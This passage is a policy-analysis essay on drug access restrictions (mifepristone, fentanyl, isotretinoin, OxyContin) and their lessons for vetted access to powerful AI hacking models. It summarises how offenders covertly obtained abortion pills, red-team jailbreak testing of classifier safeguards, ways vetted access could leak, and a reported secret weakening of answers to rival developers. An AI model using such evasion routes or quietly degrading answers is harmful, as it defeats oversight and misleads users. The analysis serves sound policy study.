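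Looking only at states where abortion stayed legal doesn't avoid the problem, because the ruling changed behavior there too. The pharmacy that Brander and colleagues studied mailed only to those states, and its daily prescriptions doubled, from 84 in the week before the leak to 170 after the ruling. New online clinics were opening, publicity was intense, and some patients from ban states may have used addresses across the border.

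Even the size of the national increase is easy to get wrong. NPR's *Despite state bans, abortions have almost doubled* (2026) compares the 2025 #WeCount total with a 2021 count by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that leaves out several states, including California. The 2025 total is about 21 percent higher than the 930,160 abortions in 2020. Abortions had already risen 8 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the in-person rule was in force.

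After mifepristone became an ordinary prescription in Ontario, the province's abortion rate was higher than projected. Ontario had no equivalent of *Dobbs*, so the higher rate cannot be a response to bans. This makes it more plausible that easier access lets some people have abortions they would otherwise have gone without, but the province's figures cannot isolate the effect of an in-person rule.

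### Prescribing under shield laws

Eight states now protect clinicians who prescribe to patients anywhere in the country. Grossi (2026), in *Telehealth Overtakes Travel in States With Total Abortion Bans*, reports estimates for residents of the 13 states with total bans:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveled to a clinic in another state | 89,620 | 64,590 |
| Telehealth from a US clinician | 24,460 | 90,460 |
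| Total | 114,080 | 155,050 |

Telehealth grew by 66,000 and travel fell by 25,000, which leaves 41,000 abortions that did not replace a trip. Some of these would previously have been informal abortions, which the table omits. Services like Aid Access were sending out about 2,200 sets of pills a month nationwide in late 2022. If they kept that pace until they switched to shield-law clinicians in mid-2023, they sent about 13,000 uncounted sets in the first half of that year, nearly a third of the 41,000. Other people may have switched from community networks, and some of the rest would probably not have had an abortion. The telehealth count is also imprecise, because some people order from two clinicians or never take the pills, and the researchers had to model a quarter of the 2025 data from online-only clinics.

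Differences between telehealth and clinic patients also fit this reading. Grossi describes a second study, which compared 12,823 patients of a telehealth service with 725 who went to a Kansas clinic, all living in Kansas or Texas. Among the Texans, 66 percent of telehealth patients lived at least 400 miles from an abortion clinic, compared with 39 percent of clinic patients. Telehealth patients were also more likely to be less than six weeks pregnant (61 percent compared with 27 percent). Many of them may never have been able to travel to a clinic.

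More recently, growth in telehealth appears to have largely replaced travel to other states. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, estimates in its March 2026 report that telehealth abortions in states with bans rose by 19,000 between 2024 and 2025, while travel from those states fell by 12,000. The national total of abortions barely changed. In Texas alone, about 42,000 residents used telehealth in 2025, up from 12,400 in 2023, according to another Guttmacher estimate.

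In Louisiana, between 770 and 900 women a month obtained pills this way in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned* (2026). Under the old rule, the state's request rate to Aid Access works out to roughly 80 a month. But clinics in the state were still open then, and far fewer people knew that they could order pills online. Those differences weaken any argument Louisiana's lawyers could make from these figures that the rule would restrict access.

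### If in-person dispensing returned

Misoprostol also ends pregnancies when taken alone. The FDA approved it for stomach ulcers, and it has none of mifepristone's special conditions, so clinicians could keep mailing it if the in-person rule came back.

Court rulings have twice led telehealth providers to offer misoprostol alone. Carafem switched to it when the Supreme Court restored the rule in January 2021. When the Fifth Circuit suspended the 2023 program in May 2026, Angel Foster's Massachusetts service, which ships pills to about 3,500 patients a month, let patients choose between getting a refund, waiting or taking misoprostol alone. Foster told NPR that the vast majority chose misoprostol, although she had warned them that it might work less well and cause more pain, nausea and vomiting.

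A restored rule might therefore move many patients to a worse drug regimen without bringing them into a clinic. If all of the roughly 27,500 telehealth patients a month switched to misoprostol alone, about 275 more of them would need further treatment for each percentage point by which its failure rate is higher. Other patients could turn to foreign pharmacies, as some already do.

Providers have an interest in telling courts and opponents that a restriction would be futile. A three-day suspension is also a weak test of what they could sustain for years. Advocates on both sides told the Associated Press that a Louisiana victory would have major consequences. Aid Access's request data from October 2020 to December 2021 may offer a better test, because they span the 90 days when the rule was back in force. If the rule pushed people toward informal pills, requests should have risen in January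 2021 and fallen after April, at least in states that allowed telehealth.

### Filling in the harm sum

The evidence can replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier harm sum. The new sum counts serious medical complications among 1,000 people who would have an abortion if telehealth were available. Studies of legal telehealth put the risk at about 0.4 percent. A generous assumption for the rule is that dispensing the drug in person cuts this to 0.3 percent, a benefit too small for the existing studies to detect or exclude. Aid Access's 3 percent of demand means 30 people go around the rule, each with a 1.0 percent risk. The distance model implies that about 100 go without an abortion, each with an unknown risk, *h*, of a serious complication from continuing the pregnancy.

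| Group | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Served through the restricted channel | 1,000 × 0.4% = 4.0 | 870 × 0.3% = 2.6 |
| Go around it | 0 | 30 × 1.0% = 0.3 |
| Go without | 0 | 100 × *h* |
| Total complications | 4.0 | 2.9 + 100 × *h* |

The rule raises total medical harm if *h* is above about 1.1 percent, or above about 1.9 percent if only 50 people go without. People who ordered from Aid Access hardly affect the result, because they were few and their risk was modest. The result depends mainly on the people who went without, and nobody has counted them.

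The value of *h* is uncertain too. Aiken, Romanova and colleagues note that the rate of hemorrhage after birth in the United States is more than five times the rates they found, which would put it above 3 percent. But they counted transfusions, and most hemorrhages do not lead to one. A fair value of *h* would require the same definition of a serious event for births as for abortions.

No study shows how many of Aid Access's users came because of the in-person rule rather than cost or state law, or how people fared after buying from websites without medical screening. The figure of 30 people going around the rule also reflects 2018–2020. Telehealth now accounts for 29 percent of abortions, and providers are ready to mail misoprostol alone, so the number today could be closer to 250, with fewer people going without. The total would then depend mainly on how often taking misoprostol alone at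 home leads to serious complications.

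## Testing restrictions where the danger is deliberate misuse

The last term in the harm sum is harm done by deliberate misusers. It is the most important term for AI, but the worked examples set it to zero or left it out. In the mifepristone dispute, it covers harm done by men who obtain the pills and give them to women who do not want an abortion.

### Pills given covertly or under pressure

Rosalie Markezich, Louisiana's co-plaintiff in the suit now on appeal, says her boyfriend coerced her into taking abortion pills. According to the State of Louisiana's *Complaint* (2025), he ordered them in her name from a California doctor in October 2023, and they came to her home by mail. She had told him that she wanted to keep the baby. When she refused the pills, he shouted at her. She was alone with him in a car and afraid, so she swallowed them to pacify him. She meant to vomit them up afterwards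 but could not, and she lost the pregnancy.

These are allegations. Judge Joseph of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana did not consider whether Markezich could sue, because he found that the state's injuries were enough for the case to go ahead. Louisiana has issued a warrant for the doctor's arrest.

In December 2024, the Ohio surgeon Hassan-James Abbas ordered mifepristone and misoprostol a day after his girlfriend told him that she was pregnant and did not want an abortion. According to the State Medical Board of Ohio's *Notice of Summary Suspension and Opportunity for Hearing* (2025), he gave an out-of-state telehealth provider his estranged wife's name, birth date and driver's license number, along with his own credit card, email address and delivery address. The board alleges that he later held his girlfriend down and forced crushed pills into her mouth. Abbas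 admitted to the board's staff that he had used his wife's identity and given his girlfriend the pills, but said that she had agreed to take them.

In May 2026 he pleaded no contest, which allows a conviction without an admission of guilt. The four charges included identity fraud and unlawful distribution of an abortion-inducing drug, and prosecutors dropped charges of abduction and evidence tampering, according to Court TV's *Surgeon accused of poisoning girlfriend with abortion pills takes a plea* (2026). He received six months in jail, according to The Blade's *Doctor gets 6 months in jail for forcing abortion drug on girlfriend* (2026).

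An Army captain, Brandon Jones-Adams, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to intentionally killing his unborn child and received 12 years in prison. He used a fake name to order mifepristone from a website and put a pill in the drink of a junior soldier who was in her 13th week of pregnancy, according to *Army officer pleads guilty during trial at JBLM to killing his unborn child* (McCaskill, 2026). His phone showed several attempts to get the drug from other sources. The Army does not say whether the website belonged to a licensed telehealth provider or an unregulated seller, so we can't tell from its account whether the in-person rule would have affected his order.

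In a third American case, a former West Point cadet has pleaded guilty to assault. According to IBTimes UK's *West Point Cadet Drugged Pregnant Girlfriend, Then Forced Abortion Pills on Her* (2026), a civil suit alleges that he drugged his pregnant girlfriend and gave her abortion pills. The claims about the pills are still allegations.

The best-documented British case is that of Stuart Worby, whom a Norwich jury convicted in October 2024. In August 2022 he dissolved mifepristone in a woman's orange juice, then inserted misoprostol into her body by deception. She miscarried at 15 weeks. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who spiked orange juice to force miscarriage convicted* says a friend's partner, Nueza Cepeda, obtained the drugs for him and pleaded guilty to supplying them. She had phoned a clinic and posed as a pregnant woman who wanted an abortion, according to the government press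 release *Man who forced abortion has sentence increased by five years* (2025). Worby paid £470 for her appointment, a prosecutor told the court in a hearing that The Independent covered. The Court of Appeal raised his sentence from 12 to 17 years.

Two other British convictions are less informative about the rule because the pills' origin is unclear. In London in December 2020, Darren Burke crushed mifepristone into his girlfriend's orange juice, but his persistence alarmed her and she did not drink it. A court convicted him of attempted poisoning (Crown Prosecution Service, *Man convicted of spiking pregnant girlfriend’s drink to cause miscarriage*), and he received 45 months in prison (Jersey Evening Post). In Scotland, a man named Doohan went to prison for a similar offense. He had looked up misoprostol at work on the day he learned of his girlfriend's pregnancy, but how he got the drugs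 is unknown, according to *‘Abortion drug killer’ imprisoned* by The Christian Institute, a campaign group that opposes abortion by mail.

### What a handover could stop

Louisiana argues that the in-person rule would have protected Markezich, both because her boyfriend could not have collected the pills and because she could have told a clinician that she did not want them. The first reason is convincing, since a man can't easily pass as a pregnant patient at a clinic. A scheme like Abbas's, which needed only a woman's personal details, would have failed there.

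The second argument overstates what the rule required. Staff did not have to see the patient alone or ask about coercion. Many clinicians would do so anyway, but a woman frightened enough to swallow pills in a car may also be too frightened to speak up at a clinic, especially if the man is in the waiting room.

Worby's method would probably have worked under the version of the American rule that Louisiana wants back, which requires neither a scan nor a supervised dose. Cepeda could have gone to a clinic, given a false date for her last period and left with the pills, unless the clinic chose to test or scan her. Before 2020, Britain required both a scan and a supervised dose, which would have made the deception much harder.

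| How the offender gets mifepristone | Handover in a clinic | Handover after an ultrasound | Swallowing the drug under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders it online in a woman's name | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Sends a woman who is not pregnant | Does not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Makes the pregnant woman go herself | Gives her a chance to speak up | Gives her a chance to speak up | Gives her a chance to speak up |
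| Buys it from an unregulated seller | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

None of these conditions would keep an offender from using misoprostol alone, either. In 2013, when the in-person rule had been in force for more than a decade, a Florida man pleaded guilty after tricking his girlfriend into taking misoprostol that he had obtained with a forged prescription. Abbas could write prescriptions himself, and in the same week he phoned in prescriptions for two anti-nausea drugs for his girlfriend.

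A restriction may also push offenders toward sellers who leave less evidence. Abbas's order was tied to his credit card and home address, and Worby's bank statement showed that he had paid for the consultation. An anonymous foreign website would have given the police less evidence.

Some men use coercion to prevent an abortion instead, and a clinic visit is harder to hide from them than a video call. Many people wrote to Aid Access because they feared a partner or relative would find out. Advocates for women have therefore taken both sides in the Louisiana case. The National Domestic Violence Hotline filed a brief against the state's request to restore the rule, while Women Injured by Abortion (2026) and allied groups argue that abortion pills make coerced abortion more common.

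### Why patient studies cannot find these cases

A handful of prosecutions show that the crime happens and that some offenders have used remote prescribing to commit it, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it happens. Other cases never reach the police. The woman Worby poisoned thought she had miscarried naturally until she found messages saying "its working" on his phone.

The telehealth studies would miss such cases even if they were fairly common, because researchers follow the person who placed the order. If Abbas's order had been part of CHAT, the patient on file would have been his estranged wife, who took nothing, and the follow-up messages would have gone to his email address. He could have ignored them, which would have put the case among the 26 percent with unknown outcomes, or reported a successful abortion. Insurance data would also miss these cases, because an offender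 who pays by card leaves no claim for the pills and the victim's hospital may record a miscarriage.

The studies are also too small to detect rare covert use. Even if CHAT could have recognized every victim and had found none among its 4,454 abortions with known outcomes, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,500. At that rate, a year with 300,000 telehealth abortions would include about 200 crimes. The reassuring evidence on complications is therefore almost no help in judging whether covert use is rare or common.

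Researchers would have to start from the victims instead. They could collect police and hospital reports of suspected poisoning, find out how each offender got the drug, and compare the number of cases involving a licensed prescriber before and after April 2021. Greater awareness would increase reporting, so they would also need to track cases involving unregulated sellers for comparison.

### Fentanyl for cancer pain

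There is better data on restrictions for other drugs. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 59 of the 63 REMS programs included elements to assure safe use in May 2023, and describes the evidence on their effectiveness as mixed. None of these programs tests a restriction on malicious use against strangers, but some show how well a restriction works when prescribers or users have reasons to get around it.

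Fast-acting fentanyl products, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose, are approved only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. Those patients have become tolerant to opioids, but the same dose can stop breathing in anyone else. From March 2012, a REMS required prescribers and pharmacists to complete training and enroll, patients to enroll and sign an agreement, and distributors to ship only to enrolled pharmacies. This design closely resembles mifepristone's current closed system.

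Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*, tested the program with an interrupted time series. They used every claim for these products in Medicare's drug benefit from 2010 to 2014, covering 99,601 prescriptions for 10,472 patients. Prescribing had been falling by 1.0 percent a month, then dropped immediately by 26.7 percent (interval 19.4 to 33.3 percent) when the program began. Opioid prescribing as a whole showed no such drop, so a general change in attitudes toward opioids can't explain the fall.

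About a year after the drop, prescribing began to climb, and it returned to its earlier level. The number of prescribers stayed down, so each doctor was writing more prescriptions on average. Marketing may explain part of the recovery, since certifying doctors does little good when a company is bribing them. Insys Therapeutics launched a fentanyl spray called Subsys in 2012, and a jury later convicted its founder and other executives of a conspiracy that involved bribing doctors to prescribe it.

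The program also failed to selectively reduce prescriptions to patients for whom the drug was not intended. Patients with no cancer diagnosis that year received 72 percent of all prescriptions. The initial fall was almost the same for patients without cancer (27.0 percent) as for patients with it (26.9 percent). Using a broader definition of cancer, Fleischman and colleagues did find that the share going to patients without it fell 7.2 percent, but this share also began rising about a year later.

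The program did better on opioid tolerance. Before it began, about 30 percent of first prescriptions went to patients with no known tolerance. That share fell by 22.5 percent (interval 6 to 36 percent), to roughly 23 percent, and kept falling even as total prescribing recovered. The training gave doctors a definite threshold for tolerance, equivalent to 60 mg of morphine a day for a week, which helped those who had not known it. It had less to teach doctors who prescribed the drug for back pain, since they presumably already knew they were not treating cancer.

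The claims don't show overdoses or what patients took instead. They also cover only Medicare, and nearly four-fifths of the prescriptions went to people under 65, who qualify mainly through disability. A later analysis of claims, five years into the program, found that 35 to 55 percent of patients had received these products inappropriately, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. There is no earlier figure to compare that with, but it is very high for a program meant to keep the drug from unsuitable patients. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* reports that, across all opioids meant only for tolerant patients, most of them under lighter rules, more than half of 153,385 episodes of use began without evidence of tolerance.

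Enforcement was nearly absent. The program had a plan for dealing with noncompliance, but after five years there was no evidence that it had removed a single prescriber for inappropriate prescribing (Hasty and Fisher, 2019, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) program shows high rates of inappropriate fentanyl prescribing*). The FDA's own fifth-year evaluation concluded that the program "is not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2019). Caleb Alexander, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studied the agency's documents, faulted the FDA for relying on surveys and missing chances to revise the program. The program relied largely on trust in the people it was meant to control until late 2020, when the FDA began requiring prescribers to document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription and pharmacies to verify it.

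### Isotretinoin and clozapine

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, causes serious birth defects, so the risk falls on someone other than the person who decides to take it. iPLEDGE, the program that restricts it, began in March 2006 and is among the strictest the FDA has imposed. A patient who could become pregnant must commit to abstinence or two forms of contraception and take a monthly pregnancy test. The pharmacy can't release the drug until the system shows a negative result.

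*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compared pregnancies exposed to the drug before and after the program began. There were 29 among 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses before iPLEDGE and 2.67 after, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.69). Those rates imply about 18 exposed pregnancies before and 11 after. The data are consistent with anything from a 60 percent fall to an 80 percent rise in the rate, by the rough method used earlier for British transfusions.

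The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit. It also measures only what iPLEDGE added to the earlier program, SMART, which already called for pregnancy tests and contraception. But it found no sign that iPLEDGE's much heavier system of registration and restrictions on dispensing made a large difference. The likely reason is that a negative test in the clinic shows only that a patient is not pregnant that day, while most of the remaining risk comes from contraception that fails or goes unused at home during the following month.

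National reports of pregnancies associated with isotretinoin fell after 2006, but this may not mean that iPLEDGE prevented pregnancies. *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events Associated With Isotretinoin* (Tkachenko, Singer and colleagues, 2019) counted 6,740 reported pregnancies from 1997 to 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, and after 2011 they ranged from 218 to 310 a year. The peak came in the year iPLEDGE began, and a new program that asks about pregnancies will record more of them. The later fall could reflect fewer pregnancies, fewer reports, fewer patients or better contraception.

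The FDA decided that the benefits of restricting clozapine no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs, and it lowers the risk of suicidal behavior. In a small share of patients it causes severe neutropenia, a severe drop in the white blood cells that fight infection, so doctors order regular blood counts. Under the REMS, doctors also had to report the results to a central registry, and pharmacies needed authorization through the REMS to dispense the drug.

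A new version of the registry ran into serious problems in November 2021, and the FDA told pharmacists that they could dispense the drug without the registry's authorization. In November 2024 the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting requirements were not necessary for safe use. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the program, and that June it removed the program. It said the risk of neutropenia remained and still advised blood tests, but concluded that the label was enough to manage the risk and that ending the program would improve access.

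Blood tests protect patients from neutropenia, clozapine's main danger. The registry required proof that the tests had been done, and a missing form could interrupt treatment for someone with a severe psychiatric illness. The FDA judged that the harm to people who went without the drug outweighed whatever harm the paperwork prevented. Patients and doctors both wanted to avoid neutropenia, so they had no strong motive to cheat, which made it easier to rely on advice about testing.

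### OxyContin and the move to heroin

The clearest measurements of displacement come from a change to OxyContin, a tablet that holds a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it slowly. People who misused the drug could crush a tablet and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version that is hard to crush and turns to gel in water. The change took away no one's permission to buy the drug, but it made one dangerous way of using it much harder everywhere at almost the same time, so its effects are unusually easy to study.

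Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 percent before the reformulation to 12.8 percent 21 months after it. In interviews with a smaller group who had misused both versions, 24 percent had found a way to defeat the new tablet's abuse deterrent and 66 percent had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. People in treatment are not typical of everyone who misused the drug, and those who stopped would be less likely to appear in the survey.

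Death records avoid that problem. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose more in the first group, starting soon after the reformulation, as would be expected if the new tablet drove people to heroin. Misuse of other painkillers before 2010 did not predict the same rise, which is evidence that these states didn't just have worse drug problems. They estimate that the reformulation accounts for as much as 80 percent of the tripling in heroin deaths after 2010.

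*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing in September 2010, a month after the new tablets arrived. The rise was steeper where heroin had already been easy to get. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each death that the new tablets prevented. Injecting also spread hepatitis C, and infections later rose much faster in the states with more OxyContin misuse.

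The size of the effect is open to dispute. Florida was closing its "pill mills," clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely, at about the same time, and heroin supply was growing. These studies also cover the first few years, when most of the affected people were already dependent. A tablet that is hard to crush might keep others from becoming dependent, and that benefit would take longer to appear. But a study of OxyContin alone would have reported a large success.

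### When harm falls and when it moves

Whether people act by mistake or on purpose seems to explain the difference between these cases better than how strict the restrictions were. The fentanyl program reduced first prescriptions to patients without opioid tolerance, which many prescribers were probably writing by mistake. It had no lasting effect on how many patients without cancer got the drug, which was a deliberate choice by prescribers. A restriction that supplies information or catches errors can work even with weak enforcement, but preventing deliberate misuse requires someone to verify people's claims and remove those who break the rules.

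Restrictions have little effect when the check is far from the act that causes the harm, as with a monthly pregnancy test, or when it repeats a precaution that people already take, as clozapine's registry did. Such a program can have near-perfect compliance and change very little, yet it still burdens everyone who uses the drug properly.

People switch to a substitute only if they have a strong motive and can get one. People dependent on OxyContin had both, and their substitute, heroin, was deadlier. Where heroin was harder to find, fewer people switched to it and died, so the amount of switching depends on what else is available when the restriction begins.

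Men who poison their partners fall between these groups. They are determined and they lie, so asking them to type a name and birth date is a weak check. But unlike people with an addiction, they need the drug only once, within a period of a few weeks, so a delay or a requirement to appear in person could stop some of them. Jones-Adams tried several sources and Worby recruited an accomplice, but court records include only the men who got the pills. They omit the men a restriction would have stopped, those who gave up when they met an obstacle.

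## Finding out what access restrictions on AI models have done so far

An AI developer's logs have the same kind of gap as those court records. A company can count the requests it blocked, but not the attacks that people gave up on or carried out with another company's model.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, began reserving their models' strongest hacking abilities for users they had vetted. The rules have changed every few months since, so judging their effects requires first establishing who could use which abilities at what time.

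### Who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software, so they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also says hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software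 maintainers will probably need tools this good. In the harm calculation used earlier for mifepristone, nearly all of them count as going without access, and the harm comes from the software flaws they did not find.

A week later Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is monitored by classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also look for distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a similar program for some biologists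 that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to spot attacks spread over many requests. It says it will not train models on the data and will log each time a person looks at it.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad. They send most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, and the company told Fortune (2026) that they would block some harmless requests at first. They trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that rate is weak evidence of their accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a million sessions are malicious and the classifiers catch them all. If they flag 5 percent of the million, 49,000 of the 50,000 flagged sessions are harmless. The rate also leaves out attackers who evaded the classifiers.

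People who go elsewhere because of a refusal are harder to count if they don't know about the refusal. According to drkpxl's *Claude Fable 5*, a post on a personal blog, Anthropic at first did not tell people developing rival language models that it was weakening Fable's answers to them. After protests, it switched to the visible handoff to Opus 4.8. Someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame the model or themselves, and a survey of people turned away by the restriction would miss them.

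OpenAI takes applications through a program now called Daybreak, which began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and used automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who do more to prove that they defend computer systems. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals need a paid account and must pass a check of their government ID. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. Organizations instead fill in a form about how they plan to use the models, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract.

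| Model or tier | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General public | Full model, except on flagged topics |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Organizations Anthropic has chosen | Same model without cybersecurity safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals from two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra |

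Users need separate approval for a still more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses. At both levels, OpenAI's systems may still block an approved user's request, slow it down or send it to another model if it looks offensive or ambiguous.

Nobody can copy the secret stored on the security key, so a thief who has only a member's password can't get in. The key does much less to stop a vetted member from passing an outsider's questions to the model.

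Honest applicants can also be denied access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks in detail, so a security researcher who is wrongly rejected has little basis for an appeal. Some will settle for the standard models and others will look for a company with fewer conditions, but OpenAI's count of approved members wouldn't include either group.

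### Eight months of changing rules

For about two months, only vetted users had access to Mythos-level abilities. On May 22, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Anthropic repeated this on June 2. On June 9, it released Fable 5 and said the safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's first model of this class for general use.

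Anthropic did have test results to support the change. Outsiders who were offered a reward had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, without finding one. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, some of them using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short trial. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. These tests measure how hard the safeguards are to break, not how much misuse took place after the release.

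The US government then used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models and restored them in July. The order applied to Glasswing's defenders as well as the public.

The order removed the models for everyone before they returned, so the episode is less similar than it may seem to the months in 2020 and 2021 when mifepristone's in-person rule was lifted, reinstated and lifted again. Comparing attacks during the shutdown with attacks before and after it would test the effect of having the models at all, not the effect of vetting. The Ontario studies of mifepristone had the same limitation.

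By September the two-level arrangement was back. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that an updated Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

The restrictions tightened again in November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The company had also limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

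Johnson's article conflates this pause on releases, which has no fixed end, with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the two and reports that no security incident prompted the training delay.

Amodei was describing what more capable models would need, so the pause doesn't show that Fable's safeguards failed. How much misuse the pause prevents depends on whether rivals hold back their models too. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart," so if rivals release theirs, anyone waiting for Anthropic's next model could soon get something similar.

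### Ten thousand flaws

Each piece of the main evidence so far addresses part of the question, but none compares harm with an AI access restriction in force to harm without it. Anthropic has counted security flaws, the research group Epoch AI has reviewed what Mythos can do, British officials have described recent attacks, and a biology trial has tested whether AI helps beginners.

Anthropic reported in its May update that the first 50 or so partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found about 400 of them. This helps defenders, who can fix the flaws they know about. But the count doesn't measure attacks prevented, because many of the flaws would never have attracted an attacker. The update describes only one specific crime that the model helped stop, a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a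 partner bank.

Anthropic separately ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. For these projects, it published the results of each stage.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
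| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that went straight to maintainers, at their request, before anyone had checked them. Of the flaws that people checked, 38 percent were less severe than the model had estimated, or not flaws at all. If the partners' total fell by the same percentage, about 6,200 would remain. That reduction may be too large, because the partners know their own code and may have checked their findings before reporting them. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

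The last row matters most for safety, because users are not safe until they install a patch, and only 14 percent of the reported flaws had one. The count was taken within the 90 days that Anthropic normally gives maintainers before publishing a flaw, and it probably missed some unannounced fixes. But according to the update, a shortage of people also kept the number low. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Restricting the model gives defenders a head start, but for much of it they were finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

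It is also unclear how many of these flaws the partners could have found with models already on sale. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Glasswing's headline number counts flaws found, so it measures the ability for which Epoch AI found weaker evidence of an advance.

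Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model, though it may also have searched harder the second time. But companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to the companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. A fair estimate of Glasswing's benefit would subtract whatever the partners would have found and fixed without it.

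Epoch AI's finding about exploitation supports restricting the model, because attackers need to exploit flaws, not just find them. The AI Security Institute's test results are consistent with this finding. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks.

The seven-month figure is also a rough estimate of how long the restriction alone could delay wider access to this level of capability. If progress had stayed on trend, other leading models would have matched Mythos Preview's April level at exploitation by about November 2026. After that, restricting Mythos Preview would protect people only if the companies behind the newer models restricted those too.

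### Leaks, and harms that vetting cannot reach

Vetting can fail to keep the wrong people out. The trade site VKTR ran a headline saying that an unauthorized group had "reportedly" gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of its launch. A headline this tentative can't establish who got in or what they did. If the report is correct, the restriction failed to keep unauthorized people out when it was supposed to matter most.

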